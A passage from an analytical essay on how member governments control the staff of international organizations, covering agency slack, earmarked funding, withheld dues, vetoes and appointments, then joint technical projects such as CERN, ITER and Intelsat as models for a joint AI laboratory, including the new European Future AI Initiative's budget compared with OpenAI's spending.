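Slack can persist even when members have the power to end it. Suppose a policy can be anywhere on a line, and a single member wants it at 0 while the staff want it at 10. The member is worse off by 1 for each step the policy moves away from 0. Overruling the staff leaves the member worse off by 3, because it has to gather information, call a meeting and quarrel in public.

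If the staff set the policy at 2, the member loses 2 by accepting it and 3 by overruling them, so it does nothing. If they set it at 5, the member overrules them and returns the policy to 0. At 3 the member loses the same either way, and staff who understand this will stop there. A researcher who measured slack by counting how often the member overruled the staff would find none, even though the policy is three steps from what the member wants. If the member lost only 1 by overruling, the staff could move the policy only to 1, and if it lost 10, they would get everything they wanted.

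Now suppose two members, one at 0 and the other at 6, must both agree before they can overrule the staff. Even if overruling costs nothing, any policy between 0 and 6 will stand, because moving it in either direction would make one of them worse off. The staff choose 6. If overruling also costs each member 3, the staff can go as far as 9, because the member at 6 could gain at most 3 by bringing the policy back, which only just covers the cost.

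The voting rule greatly affects how much slack the staff have. If we add a third member at 2, make overruling free again, and let any two members overrule the staff, then only a policy of 2 is safe from being overruled, although the members disagree as much as before. The members at 0 and 2 would bring a policy of 6 down to 2, and those at 2 and 6 would raise a policy of 0 to 2.

The example illustrates Pollack's argument that the Commission has less freedom where a majority can correct it and more where governments need unanimity. It also shows how a divided membership can look like runaway staff. If the three members needed unanimity to overrule the staff, the staff could keep the policy at 6 even if the member at 0 objected, because the member at 6 would not want to move it back.

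### Three explanations for little visible slack

Members may rarely correct an organization because their control works, because the staff share their aims, or because the staff are hiding what they do. The example with one member can produce the same visible result in each case:

| Explanation | Staff want | Cost of overruling | Policy the member sees | Actual policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control works | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
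| Shared aims | 0.1 | 8 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Hidden slack | 10 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10 |

In all three cases the member sees a policy of 0.1 and overrules nobody, but the advice for each is different. If control works, the member should keep it. If the staff share its aims, some of the control probably wastes money and might even drive good people away. If the staff are hiding something, the member urgently needs better information.

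The World Food Programme shows how hard it is to choose between these explanations. Heldt and colleagues found no slack there and would attribute this to staffing rules that favored the members. *Delegation and Stewardship in International Organizations* (Jankauskas 2021), based on interviews with officials and member governments, offers a different explanation. In it, the Programme's staff act as "stewards" who try to balance the members' competing wishes and find solutions in everyone's interest, and the members in return trust them and rely on softer, more informal control. Jankauskas found that organizations with similar formal controls differ greatly in how much their members use them.

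Lall's history of the Programme partly supports the idea of shared aims, since its staff kept to their mandate, though sometimes against American wishes. The governing committee almost never rejected a proposal, which fits any of the three explanations. It also fits a simpler one, that staff anticipated what the most powerful members would accept.

*More control–less agency slack* (Jankauskas, Knill and Bayerlein 2024) argues that slack depends on the staff's character as well as on control, whereas principal-agent research usually assumes that more control means less slack. Control reduces officials' room for maneuver, but it doesn't determine how hard they will try to get around it. Two secretariats under identical rules could therefore behave differently. *Principal-Agent Analysis and International Delegation* (Pollack 2007) discusses a related complaint, that principal-agent analysis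 fails to predict when agents will have autonomy and influence. A theory based only on controls would probably have that problem.

Researchers can separate control from shared aims by looking at what happens when control weakens for reasons unrelated to the staff, such as an election that distracts a major government. Suppose governments used to tolerate a policy drift of only 0.1 before overruling staff, and now tolerate a drift of up to 8. Staff who wanted a drift of 10 all along will let the policy move to 8, while staff who wanted 0.1 will leave it where it is.

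A change in the members' wishes also helps show whether staff follow them because of tight control or because of shared aims. If the member now wants 5, tightly controlled staff have to move the policy to about 5. Staff who shared its old aim and are hard to overrule can stay at 0.1, because the member would lose 4.9 by leaving the policy there and 8 by overruling them. The World Bank faced such a change. Its lending shifted most clearly after threats to its funding, which suggests that pressure caused much of the shift and that many of its staff had not shared the new environmental aims from the start.

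Interviews and surveys can help too, though officials have good reason to describe themselves as loyal. Their accounts are more convincing if the governments say the same, as they did in Jankauskas's study, or if staff turn down an easy chance to expand their budget or mandate.

None of these methods reliably detects hidden slack, because the staff may already be doing what they want while the reports still show 0.1. To detect it, members need information from sources other than the staff, such as surprise inspections, outside audits or direct measurement of results. They also need to choose the right thing to measure. *Aiming at the Wrong Targets*, a working paper on the World Bank's environmental and natural resource projects, deals with shallow performance targets, which a project can meet without achieving much. Members are even less likely to find such problems if officials designed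 the organization with few oversight meetings, as Johnson describes.

The governments behind a joint AI project would depend on its staff for most of what they knew about its models. They could learn little from a few years without visible problems unless they had also sent in their own experts to test what the staff reported.

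## How far budgets and appointments give states control

Governments that want to change what a secretariat does usually try to do so through its budget or senior appointments. A few strong states have used both very effectively, but the membership as a whole gets much less control from them. Even strong states find it easier to stop an organization from doing something than to make it do something else.

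### Earmarked money

Donors who earmark their contributions to a UN agency decide how the money is spent, a choice that otherwise belongs to the agency's governing board. According to *How Funding Sidelined Multilateralism at the United Nations* (Graham 2024), donors earmarked 61 percent of the UN's total budget of $60 billion in 2021, and nearly 80 percent of contributions to the UN bodies that deliver aid and run projects.

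Graham traces this to small rule changes in the 1960s. The UN's early technical assistance programs relied on voluntary contributions, which already gave donors some influence, since they could give less. But the rules prohibited earmarks, so collective bodies still decided where the money went. Then the Netherlands and Sweden offered contributions for specific purposes, and the members changed the rules to accept them. The UN Development Programme lifted its ban in 1967. Graham finds that these governments wanted to add to the UN's ordinary income so that it could do more, and did not intend to take control away from the collective bodies. Decades later, donors began to use earmarked money in place of ordinary contributions, partly to limit what the UN did.

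An earmark changes an agency's spending only if it exceeds what the board would have spent on that purpose anyway. Suppose a health agency's board wants to split a budget of 100 equally between clinics and vaccines. If a donor earmarks 40 for vaccines, the board can add 10 from its free money and still spend 50 on each. If the donor earmarks 80 for vaccines, only 20 is left for clinics. With 80 percent of the money earmarked, earmarks must often exceed what the board would have chosen, although different donors' wishes may partly cancel out.

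Equal voting on UN boards is therefore worth less to poor countries than it seems. Rich countries also have less reason to complain about being outvoted, as Graham points out. Graham's earlier article, *Money and multilateralism*, calls the result an increasingly bilateral UN, in which more of the work comes from arrangements with single donors.

The WHO also depends on voluntary contributions. In the early 2020s, members' dues covered less than a fifth of its budget, and donors tied most of the rest to particular purposes. In 2022 the members agreed to raise dues in stages until they covered half of the core budget.

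Earmarking gives a donor good control over what an agency works on, but less over how well it does the work. Staff still write the plans and run the projects, and an official with a favorite project can look for a donor to fund it. Donors accept that earmarked money is unpredictable, distorts priorities and raises costs. In the 2018 Funding Compact, UN member governments promised more flexible money and the agencies promised to be more open and efficient, but by early 2024 unearmarked money had fallen as a share of voluntary contributions. Each donor would like the others to give without earmarks while it keeps control of its own gift. Graham expects that any real shift away from earmarks would probably reduce total contributions, because donors use the UN partly as a substitute for their own aid programs.

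### Withholding dues

A government can't earmark its dues, but it can refuse to pay them. The UN's main penalty for this is weak. A member can lose its vote in the General Assembly once it owes two years' dues.

The United States has changed UN policy by withholding money at least twice. In 1985 Congress passed a law cutting American payments unless the largest contributors got more say over the budget. The next year the General Assembly agreed to seek consensus on the budget before voting, which gave those contributors something close to a veto. In 1999 Congress offered to pay much of what the United States owed if the UN lowered the American share of its costs. In December 2000 the Assembly cut the American share of the regular budget from 25 to 22 percent. Other countries had already planned their budgets for 2001, so the media owner Ted Turner gave about $34 million to cover that year's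 shortfall.

UNESCO is the clearest case of a state withholding money and failing to gain control. When UNESCO admitted Palestine in 2011, American law required the government to stop paying at once. UNESCO lost 22 percent of its budget, and the United States lost its vote there two years later. Palestine was still a member when the United States rejoined in 2023. The cutoff may have discouraged other agencies from admitting Palestine, but at UNESCO it mainly reduced what the staff could do. The recent American arrears to the UN have also reduced its capacity more obviously than they have changed any particular policy.

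In both successful cases, Congress asked for something specific that the Assembly could grant in a single vote, and the UN could expect to be paid if it agreed. The demands concerned budgets and procedure rather than policy. The threat to the World Bank's funding in the 1980s was a partial exception, since it helped change what the Bank lent for. At UNESCO, by contrast, the majority had just voted for the policy the United States objected to, and American officials had no legal power to offer a compromise.

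Few governments can gain influence by withholding their contributions. The poorest members each owe the UN 0.001 percent of its regular budget, or roughly $35,000 for 2026, and the UN would not change a program to recover so little.

### Two executive heads

The Security Council recommends a candidate for secretary-general, and any of its five permanent members can veto the choice. In November 1996, 14 of the Council's 15 members supported a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, an Egyptian diplomat. The United States, which had clashed with him over Bosnia and accused him of reforming the UN too slowly, vetoed it. The Council then recommended Kofi Annan, a UN official from Ghana whom the American government favored. But helping to choose Annan did not give the United States control over what he said in office. In 2004 he called the American-led invasion of Iraq illegal.

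Removing José Bustani took more votes. Bustani, a Brazilian diplomat, was the first head of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which inspects chemical sites and checks that governments destroy their chemical weapons. The members reelected him unanimously in 2000. Two years later, the United States accused him of mismanagement and asked for his removal. Bustani thought the real reason was his effort to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention, which would have sent his inspectors there and complicated the case for war.

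In April 2002 a special session dismissed Bustani by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Abstentions did not count, so the votes of about a third of the members were enough. In July 2003 the administrative tribunal of the International Labour Organization, which hears staff disputes for many international bodies, ruled that the dismissal was unlawful. It held that letting members dismiss an executive head at will would undermine the independence of international officials. The tribunal awarded Bustani damages and the pay for the rest of his term, but he did not get the job back.

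If the accusations of mismanagement were right, the members used a legitimate power badly, but if Bustani was right about Iraq, one government persuaded enough others to help it interfere. Either way, the ruling came more than a year too late to protect the organization's independence in his case, though it may make later dismissals more awkward.

### The empty court in Geneva

The WTO's Appellate Body was the highest court for trade disputes. According to *Issues Concerning the WTO Appellate Body*, by Japan's trade ministry (METI), it had seven members, three of whom heard each case. Appointing a member requires consensus, so any government can block it. The Obama administration blocked the reappointment of some members but later let others fill the posts. The first Trump administration blocked every replacement as terms ended. After December 10, 2019, the court had too few members to hear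 appeals, and by December 2020 it had none.

The United States complained that the court had outgrown its mandate. It objected to members finishing cases after their terms had expired, to late reports, and to the court treating its own rulings as precedents. Other governments spent two years trying to meet these objections. In November 2019 they offered a draft decision that, among other things, limited appeals to questions of law (South Centre, *Lights Go Out at the WTO's Appellate Body*, 2019), but the United States still refused.

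The United States gives much the same reasons today. In *U.S. Statements at the April 21, 2026, DSB Meeting* (2026), the Office of the US Trade Representative argues that the dispute system made new rules that Congress had never approved. This charge of runaway autonomy does not meet the strict definition, because three-quarters of the WTO's members can adopt a binding interpretation of its agreements, which gave them a way to correct the court. Most members want the court back. On November 24, 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 of the 166 members that they start filling the vacancies, and the United States rejected the proposal for the 102nd time, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

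The United States has not obtained the reformed court it says it wants, but it has gained some freedom from the existing rules. A government that loses a case before a panel, the lower level of the system, can appeal to a court that isn't functioning, and the ruling then never takes effect. Kanth (2026), in *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*, reports that the United States did this in February 2026 with a ruling against some of its tax credits. Brazil is now asking for a panel on American duties of 25 and 12.5 percent on its goods. If Brazil wins, the United States could appeal that ruling too.

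The other members have mostly stopped trying to overcome the block and now work around it. In 2020 some of them set up a substitute in which three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear appeals between participating governments. By September 2026 it covered 62 WTO members and 60.4 percent of world trade (The Brussels Times, *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme*, 2026). The European Union, China and Japan belong to it, but it can't help a country with a complaint against the United States, which hasn't joined.

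### Who gets loans, and on what terms

Lending is different because no single state can formally block a loan. The United States has about 16 percent of the votes at the World Bank's main lending arm, and ordinary loans need only a simple majority. Between January 1977 and April 1978, the World Bank and similar lenders voted on more than 500 loans. The United States opposed 10 and abstained on 17, and all 27 went ahead. Between 1992 and 1996, it cast more than 100 votes against development bank loans on environmental grounds and almost always lost. Judging by these votes alone, the United States seems to have little control over individual loans.

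Studies of who receives the loans suggest otherwise. But countries friendly to the United States may also differ in ways that make them better borrowers. Axel Dreher, Jan-Egbert Sturm and James Vreeland avoided much of this problem by studying the ten elected seats on the Security Council. Countries hold these seats for two years and can't be reelected immediately, and in some regions they largely take turns. A country can therefore become politically valuable for a short time without any change in its economy.

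*Global Horse Trading* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2008), which used data on 197 countries from 1951 to 2004, found that countries on the UN Security Council were more likely to be in IMF programs. *Development aid and international politics* (Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland 2009), which covered 157 countries from 1970 to 2004, found that Council members got more World Bank projects but not larger loans.

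IMF loans to Council members also come with fewer conditions. Dreher, Sturm and Vreeland (2013), in *Politics and IMF Conditionality*, counted the policy conditions in 314 IMF programs in 101 countries between 1992 and 2008. The IMF's data list a condition again each time staff review it, so they divided each program's total by its length in quarters. An average program had about eight conditions, and programs for Council members had about two and a half fewer. The difference was clearest for steps a government has to take before it gets any money and for targets it has to meet to keep getting it. It was weaker for structural reforms, which the IMF enforces more loosely.

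Dreher and colleagues think that the IMF's main shareholders trade easier terms for votes on the Council. Their data fit that explanation but do not show the trade itself. In Asia and Latin America, the largest countries win seats most often, so membership is not random. The pattern also does not hold at every lender, since Dreher and Lang cite two studies that found no effect of Council membership on lending by the Inter-American Development Bank. They cite another that found Japan using its influence at the Asian Development Bank much as the United States is thought to do elsewhere.

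### Influence without a phone call

Clark and Dolan (2020), in *Pleasing the Principal*, found a similar bias in the World Bank's conditions but doubt that governments bargained for it. They studied 595 loans made between 2005 and 2018 as general support for government budgets. The Bank's board approves such a loan only after the borrower has made the policy changes the Bank requires. Clark and Dolan tested whether each country faced more conditions in years when its votes in the UN General Assembly were further from those of the United States.

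Moving from the closest voting position in the data to the most distant was associated with about 30 percent more conditions, spread over about 60 percent more policy areas. A more typical change, of one standard deviation, was associated with only 5 percent more conditions and 10 percent more areas. The result for policy areas is more reliable. The link with the number of conditions was no longer statistically significant when the analysis allowed for each year separately, or when it excluded loans with missing data, which made up over 40 percent of the sample.

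A seat on the Security Council made no difference to a loan's terms, although a country that could trade its vote should have been able to get easier ones. Current and former Bank officials did not recall any request to soften a loan. The finding surprised them, and they struggled to explain it. Clark and Dolan suggest that staff speed up loans for countries the United States likes, and that faster loans can include fewer conditions. Staff may do this deliberately because the Bank needs American money, or they may see borrowers as American officials do. Americans made up about a quarter of the Bank's staff between 2006 and 2015, while the next largest nationality made up 6 percent.

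The study can't fully rule out another explanation. A new government may change both its UN votes and its economic policy, and staff may ask for more reforms because they think the new policy is worse. Comparing a country with itself over time controls for its permanent features but not for a change like this.

Other evidence suggests that the United States actively pressures the Bank. Fleck and Kilby (2001), in *World Bank Independence*, found significant American influence on the Bank's lending to 110 countries between 1968 and 2002, though the pattern varied by president. Kersting and Kilby (2016), in *Do Domestic Politics Shape U.S. Influence in the World Bank?*, reexamined four studies and found that their results were driven by years of divided government in the United States. A president who can't get aid for a friendly country through Congress may turn to the Bank instead. If the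 bias came only from the staff's own outlook, it should not depend so much on which party controls Congress. But staff who worry about the Bank's funding might react to Congress without being asked, so both explanations may be partly right.

### How staff adjust in advance

*The Limits of Expertise in International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2026) uses a formal model to show how staff could favor a powerful state without any instruction from it. The staff in the model care only about getting projects approved. Suppose an approved project is worth 3 to them, the effort of preparing it subtracts 1, and a rejection subtracts another 1 through lost reputation. They gain 2 from an approval and lose 2 from a rejection, so they propose a project only if they think it has at least an even chance of approval.

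That chance depends on whether the powerful state likes the project. If the state has 16 percent of the votes and likes the project, the staff need about 40 percent of the other members' votes for a majority. If it dislikes the project, they need about 60 percent. With a 30 percent vote share, the figures would be 29 and 71 percent. So staff will propose a fairly weak project that the powerful state likes but hold back a somewhat better one that it dislikes. Malis and his co-authors call this "shading". On average, the funded projects that the powerful state supports will be less useful for development than the other funded projects, even if the state has no preference for useless ones.

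The more members trust the staff's judgment, the less shading there is. When staff know little about a project's value, the other members disagree about it. Half of them might support it, in which case the powerful state's votes decide whether it passes. When everyone knows that the staff are almost always right, nearly all the other members follow their assessment. Support is then close to zero or 100 percent, and the powerful state's votes rarely matter.

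The model therefore implies that an organization can be too expert to survive. Once staff no longer need the powerful state's votes, that state may get so little from the organization that it leaves. But if the staff know too little, the other members have no reason to pay for their advice. Those members may even want the powerful state to have a fairly large vote share, because staff then propose more projects. They would not want that share to approach half, since almost anything the powerful state liked would pass. Harry Dexter White, the chief American negotiator of the IMF's founding rules, made a similar point when he doubted that many countries would join a fund that one or two members controlled.

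The model shows that shading is possible, but not that it is common. It leaves out the trading of votes for favors, which Dreher and his co-authors think happens at the IMF. It also doesn't easily explain the World Bank, whose staff are among the most expert in the field yet still seem to favor countries friendly to the United States. Perhaps even their expertise isn't enough, or perhaps they worry more about the next American contribution than about the vote on one loan.

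If staff do adjust in advance, counting open conflicts understates a strong state's influence. The United States lost all those votes on loans, but the count leaves out any loans that staff never proposed because they knew the United States would oppose them. Clark and Dolan cite legal research showing that the Bank's management did consider predictable American objections when deciding which loans to bring forward. This anticipation by staff is also the closest a powerful state comes to directing an organization rather than blocking it. But it works when staff can guess what the state wants, and it may fail when the state wants something new.

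### Why the membership gets less from the same levers

Vetoes explain much of the difference between blocking and directing, because one member can block a candidate but all must agree to appoint one. Suppose five members each have a veto over an appointment, and one of them wants a candidate whom each of the other four would independently accept with a probability of 80 percent. That member could certainly block the candidate, but has only about a 41 percent chance (0.8 to the fourth power) of getting the candidate appointed.

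Founders often included vetoes and exit rights to protect weak states. In *How legal safeguards stabilise power relations in international organisations*, Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans found such safeguards more often where the founding members were more unequal. Exit clauses appear in 41 percent of founding treaties that require unanimity, 57 percent of those with majority voting and equal votes, and 77 percent of those with weighted votes. States that could not block a decision were apparently more likely to insist on an exit clause. Daßler and colleagues think that Western powers, as they lose their ability to win votes, now use the same safeguards to block decisions or threaten to leave.

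A small country has the same formal power as the United States to block a WTO appointment, but it would have trouble doing so for seven years because larger members could threaten its trade or aid. Its exit would also do the others little harm. Small states sometimes gain from a temporary position. Dreher and Lang cite a finding that EU members negotiate a larger share of the EU's budget while they sit on the Security Council. But such gains go to one government at a time and don't help the members steer a secretariat together.

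Collective control requires many governments to agree on what they want and do their share of the monitoring. Members sometimes manage this, as when they changed the UN's budget procedure in 1986, though it took an American threat. Daßler and his co-authors propose special privileges to keep declining and rising powers involved, and special penalties for powerful members that leave. The privileges would be easier to grant than the penalties would be to enforce, since a state that has left can refuse to pay.

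## What has gone wrong in joint technical projects

Most research on international organizations deals with bodies that lend money, deliver aid or settle disputes. A joint AI project would instead have to build something difficult. Groups of governments have together built a particle laboratory, a satellite network and much of a fusion reactor. These projects may be a better *reference class*, the set of past cases used to make a first estimate, than international organizations in general.

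Joint technical projects resemble an AI laboratory in several ways. The members spend heavily on equipment before they see any return, the engineers know far more than most delegates, and it is fairly obvious in the end whether the machine works. But an accelerator, unlike an AI model, can't be copied onto a disk and stolen, and a government that quarrels with the staff of a physics laboratory has little to fear from them. We can therefore expect to learn much more from these projects about money and delay than about staff who hold something dangerous.

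### CERN

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory on the Franco-Swiss border, is the usual example of a joint project that worked. Twelve governments founded it in 1954. *Science4Peace* (2025), a plea for scientific cooperation across political divides, describes CERN's aim as uniting former adversaries through peaceful research. CERN now has 25 members, which pay dues in proportion to their national income. No member has to pay more than a quarter of the total, and Germany, the largest contributor, pays about a fifth. The dues bring in well over a billion Swiss francs a year.

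Each member has one vote on CERN's governing council. Most decisions need a simple majority and the budget needs two-thirds, though in practice the council tries to get close to unanimity. CERN owns the accelerators, while universities and institutes from many countries build most of the detectors. The founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public, so no member can keep a discovery from the others.

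These rules are a lot like the UN's, with compulsory dues and equal votes, yet CERN has not faced uncertainty each summer about how to pay its staff. The difference is probably due to its members, which are fairly similar countries whose own physicists use the machines. If a government stopped paying, its universities would complain. Foreign ministries also have little to disagree about in particle physics.

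*Climate, Science, and the FCC* (2026), which defends a plan for a much larger collider, credits more than seventy years of recurrent funding with building a network of laboratories and expertise. It also acknowledges that governments approve budgets every year while large scientific projects take decades. CERN's members have sometimes used these yearly approvals to save money. Spain left in 1969 and returned in 1983. In 1996, two years after the council approved the Large Hadron Collider, Germany pressed for savings and the council cut everyone's contributions by several percent.

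The collider also produced CERN's best-known case of slack. In 2001 the managers told the council that the collider would cost far more than planned. A review put the overrun at about 480 million francs for the accelerator alone, on an original budget of 2.6 billion. The council brought in an outside committee under Robert Aymar, then head of ITER, and the committee criticized CERN's cost control. CERN cut other research, borrowed €300 million from the European Investment Bank and postponed the collider's start from 2005 to 2007. The council later appointed Aymar director-general.

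CERN's Large Hadron Collider finally started in September 2008, broke down nine days later and was out of action for more than a year. In 2012 its experiments found the Higgs boson, the particle physicists had most wanted to find.

The members learned about the overrun late, whether the managers had hidden it or failed to see it. But once they knew, they could order a review, change the leadership and decide what to cut. The council did not need a single powerful member to threaten its funding. Nielson and Tierney describe this kind of correctable slack at the World Bank.

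CERN's members can also use it for foreign policy when enough of them agree. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the council decided to end cooperation with Russia, and the agreements expired in November 2024. *Science4Peace* objects to such political restrictions on research. The members made the decision openly and together, so it was not interference by a powerful few.

### ITER

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction in southern France. Its members are China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States. When they signed the agreement in 2006, they expected construction to cost about €5 billion and hoped to produce the first plasma, the hot gas in which fusion takes place, in 2016.

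In July 2024 the organization presented a schedule in which research begins in 2034 and experiments with deuterium and tritium, the fuel mixture a power plant would use, begin in 2039. The new plan raised the cost by about €5 billion, to roughly €25 billion.

Even this total is uncertain, because the members provide about nine-tenths of their contributions as components instead of cash. The EU, as host, is responsible for about 45 percent of construction and the other six members for about 9 percent each. Each member has its own agency that orders parts from its own industry, and nobody has all the bills. The US Department of Energy estimated in 2018 that the true cost was $65 billion, which ITER disputed.

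Governments like paying in kind because the money goes to companies at home, whose engineers learn to make the parts. Members share the intellectual property the project produces, and several make the same kind of component so that each can learn how. Europe and South Korea, for example, both build sections of the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that surrounds the plasma. The central staff must then fit together parts from suppliers they did not choose and cannot dismiss.

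Changing the design is particularly hard. Suppose a change would benefit the project by 10 but cost the member that makes the part 3. A member with a 9 percent stake gets about 0.9 of the benefit and pays all of the 3, so it has good reason to refuse. If the members split the cost in cash according to their stakes, the same member would pay only about 0.3 and would agree. ITER did not set up a reserve fund to pay for such changes until 2015.

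The most important decisions, including the choice of director-general, need unanimity, and the agreement allows votes on others to be weighted by contribution. Bargaining between members affected the project before it began. Europe and Japan spent well over a year competing to host the reactor, and to settle the dispute Europe agreed to support a Japanese candidate for director-general.

An outside assessment in 2013 found serious failings in ITER's management and urged the members to replace the director-general quickly. In 2015 they appointed Bernard Bigot, who had run France's atomic energy commission. The members could therefore correct the staff, though slowly, but they had much less power to make each other move faster. Payments were also unreliable. For 2008, the US Congress approved about $11 million of the $160 million the administration had requested for the project.

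The governing rules are only partly to blame for the delay, since nobody has built a machine like this before. In 2022 the French nuclear regulator, which belongs to neither the staff nor the board, held up the assembly of the reactor. Engineers also found vessel sections whose edges did not match well enough to weld, as well as cracks in cooling pipes. Still, seven rivals have kept the project going despite very poor relations, and Russia went on delivering components after 2022.

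### Intelsat

Intelsat, the organization that set up the first global network of communications satellites, moved much faster than ITER and had to cover its own costs. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), which proposes it as a template for a joint AI project, concentrates on Intelsat's early years. The United States, several European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia signed interim agreements in 1964. The first satellite was launched a year later, and by 1969 the network covered the world, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

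The members invested capital and paid for the service they used. In return they got a share of the profits, access to the technical information, and contracts in proportion to their investment. To win those contracts, a member's companies had to be competitive on price and quality. This requirement avoided ITER's problem of having to accept parts from everyone, but it meant that American companies won most of the work.

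Votes depended on expected use, which gave the United States about 60 percent at the start. New members could take up to 17 percent of the votes between them, with the founders' shares shrinking in proportion, and the American share could not fall below 50.5 percent. (Forethought gives the initial share as 60.1 percent. Reducing that by 17 percent leaves less than half, so the true figure was probably 61.)

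The United States could therefore block any decision, but for fourteen kinds of important decision it needed another 12.5 percent of the votes beyond its own. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5 percent together, so at least one European government had to agree. For some of these decisions, including budgets, contracts and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after sixty days. The Europeans could delay those decisions but not block them if the other three allies all sided with the United States. Forethought reports that the members made most decisions unanimously, which may mean that they agreed or that nobody bothered to propose what the United States opposed.

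Intelsat's manager was COMSAT, an American company that Congress had created in 1962. Carriers such as AT&T held half of its shares and the general public held the other half, and the president appointed three of its fifteen directors. COMSAT also represented the United States, the largest member, on Intelsat's governing committee, so it was supervising itself. This is close to what critics of interference fear, although the other governments had accepted it from the start.

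European governments accepted it because they had little choice. They considered threatening to build a rival system, but realized that their technology was not good enough. In their joint rocket program, the European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO), Britain built the first stage of the rocket, France the second and West Germany the third, and the program never put a satellite into orbit. When France and West Germany wanted to launch a communications satellite called Symphonie in the early 1970s, they had to ask the United States, which agreed on condition that they did not use it commercially in competition with Intelsat. Control of rockets gave the United States power that Intelsat's voting rules could not remove.

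American dominance inside the organization did not last, however. The interim agreements required the members to negotiate permanent ones, which took effect in 1973. The permanent agreements capped the American vote at 40 percent, regardless of how much the United States used the system, and transferred COMSAT's management role to Intelsat itself by 1979. They also created an assembly in which each country had one vote. The United States had expected to lose influence in these talks and had accepted that in 1964 in exchange for a quick start. A renegotiation date is a weak promise if the powerful member can ignore it, but it worked in this case, perhaps because the United States wanted allies in the network more than it wanted a permanent majority.

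Competition caused Intelsat more trouble than its staff did. National satellite systems appeared in the 1970s, regional ones in the 1980s and fiber-optic cables in the 1990s. Intelsat had to cut its prices in rich countries to keep customers, and its rules against price discrimination required it to cut them in poor countries too. After the Cold War ended, the United States also lost much of its interest in using satellites to win over poor countries. The members privatized Intelsat in 2001.

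Whether the sale of Intelsat counts as a failure depends on the organization's purpose. Intelsat had built its network and run it for more than thirty years, and a public body is less necessary once private companies can provide the same service. The members chose to sell, so this was not a case of staff breaking away. Lall counts earned income as one source of staff autonomy, but Intelsat had to compete for customers to earn that income, and it still lost its members' support.

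### The European Future AI Initiative

Governments have now started a joint project in AI. On December 2, 2026, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland, together with the European Commission, launched the European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) at a summit in Paris. According to the official announcement, Élysée's *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), it will be an open, non-profit research laboratory for work that is too long-term for venture capital and needs too much computing power for universities.

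The laboratory's legal form is a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), which lets at least three EU countries set up a joint body with the Commission's approval. The Commission has promised to speed up that approval. The consortium's statutes will determine voting rights, so it is too early to judge how well seven governments could control the laboratory or how easily one could block it. Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026) reports that an advisory committee includes Piotr Sankowski, head of the Polish research institute IDEAS. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* gives the second quarter of 2027 as the expected start of operations.

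EFAI is to start with a little over €1 billion, whereas CERN gets more than €1 billion every year. Private partners, including the chipmaker AMD and Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of a German supermarket group, have committed €800 million over five years. If the starting sum includes this money, public budgets supply only a little over €200 million of it in cash.

The participating countries also plan to provide 100 million hours a year on graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train AI models, for five years. This is equivalent to running about 11,400 chips continuously. At an illustrative price of €2 an hour, it would be worth €200 million a year, or another €1 billion over the five years.

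The computing time is a contribution in kind, as at ITER, but delays do less harm. If one country's computer is late, researchers can use the others, whereas a fusion reactor cannot work without a section of its vessel. But training a single large model across machines in several countries is difficult, and each government could reduce the hours it provides if its own scientists complained. The members will therefore have strong influence over the laboratory for as long as it depends on their computers. They will have less control over how its results are used, because work that EFAI publishes as open science will be available to everyone.

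### A quarter at OpenAI

OpenAI's operating costs were about $20.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which gives a sense of how much frontier AI costs. That figure is the sum of its $10 billion in revenue, reported in The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026), and its $10.9 billion operating loss, reported in Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026).

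That is an underestimate because the adjusted loss excludes $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The article also warns that an operating loss is not the same as cash spent.

To compare the two in dollars, one can use the rate in ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026), where €10 billion equals $11.4 billion:

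| | Billion dollars |
|---|---|
| EFAI's starting sum | 1.1 |
| OpenAI's research and development, average quarter of 2025 | 4.8 |
| OpenAI's operating costs, third quarter of 2026 | 20.9 |
| The same, including pay in shares | 23.5 |

OpenAI's costs in that quarter were about 18 times EFAI's starting sum, so the company would spend that sum in roughly five days. Including the computing time, valued at €2 an hour, would extend this to ten days.

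The comparison is a bit harsh, since OpenAI's costs include serving and selling to customers, which a research laboratory does not have to do. RTTNews reports that OpenAI spent $19.18 billion on research and development in 2025, more than $10 billion of it on services from Microsoft. At that rate EFAI's starting sum would last about three weeks. But the private partners' money is spread over five years, and OpenAI's costs are growing fast. Its operating loss in the second quarter was $10.1 billion on revenue about a third lower, which implies that its quarterly costs rose in three months by some $4 billion, more than three times EFAI's starting sum.

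I think EFAI has enough money for a serious research institute but far too little to compete in building the largest models. That doesn't prove it is too weak for its mandate, because the founders want to go beyond large language models, and a small team with a good idea might not need a frontier company's budget. But the plan to be "world-class" will be hard to meet if the new idea also needs very large computers.

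European plans for AI have often exceeded the money committed to them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) cites a July 2024 news report that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen had signaled support for a €100 billion "CERN for AI". EFAI's starting sum is about 1 percent of that. In July 2026 the EU also opened bidding for up to seven AI "gigafactories", which are large computing centers. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that only about €1 billion of the €30 billion had been committed by then. More money may well follow in both cases, but a laboratory cannot use it to hire people until it arrives.

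### How much four cases can support

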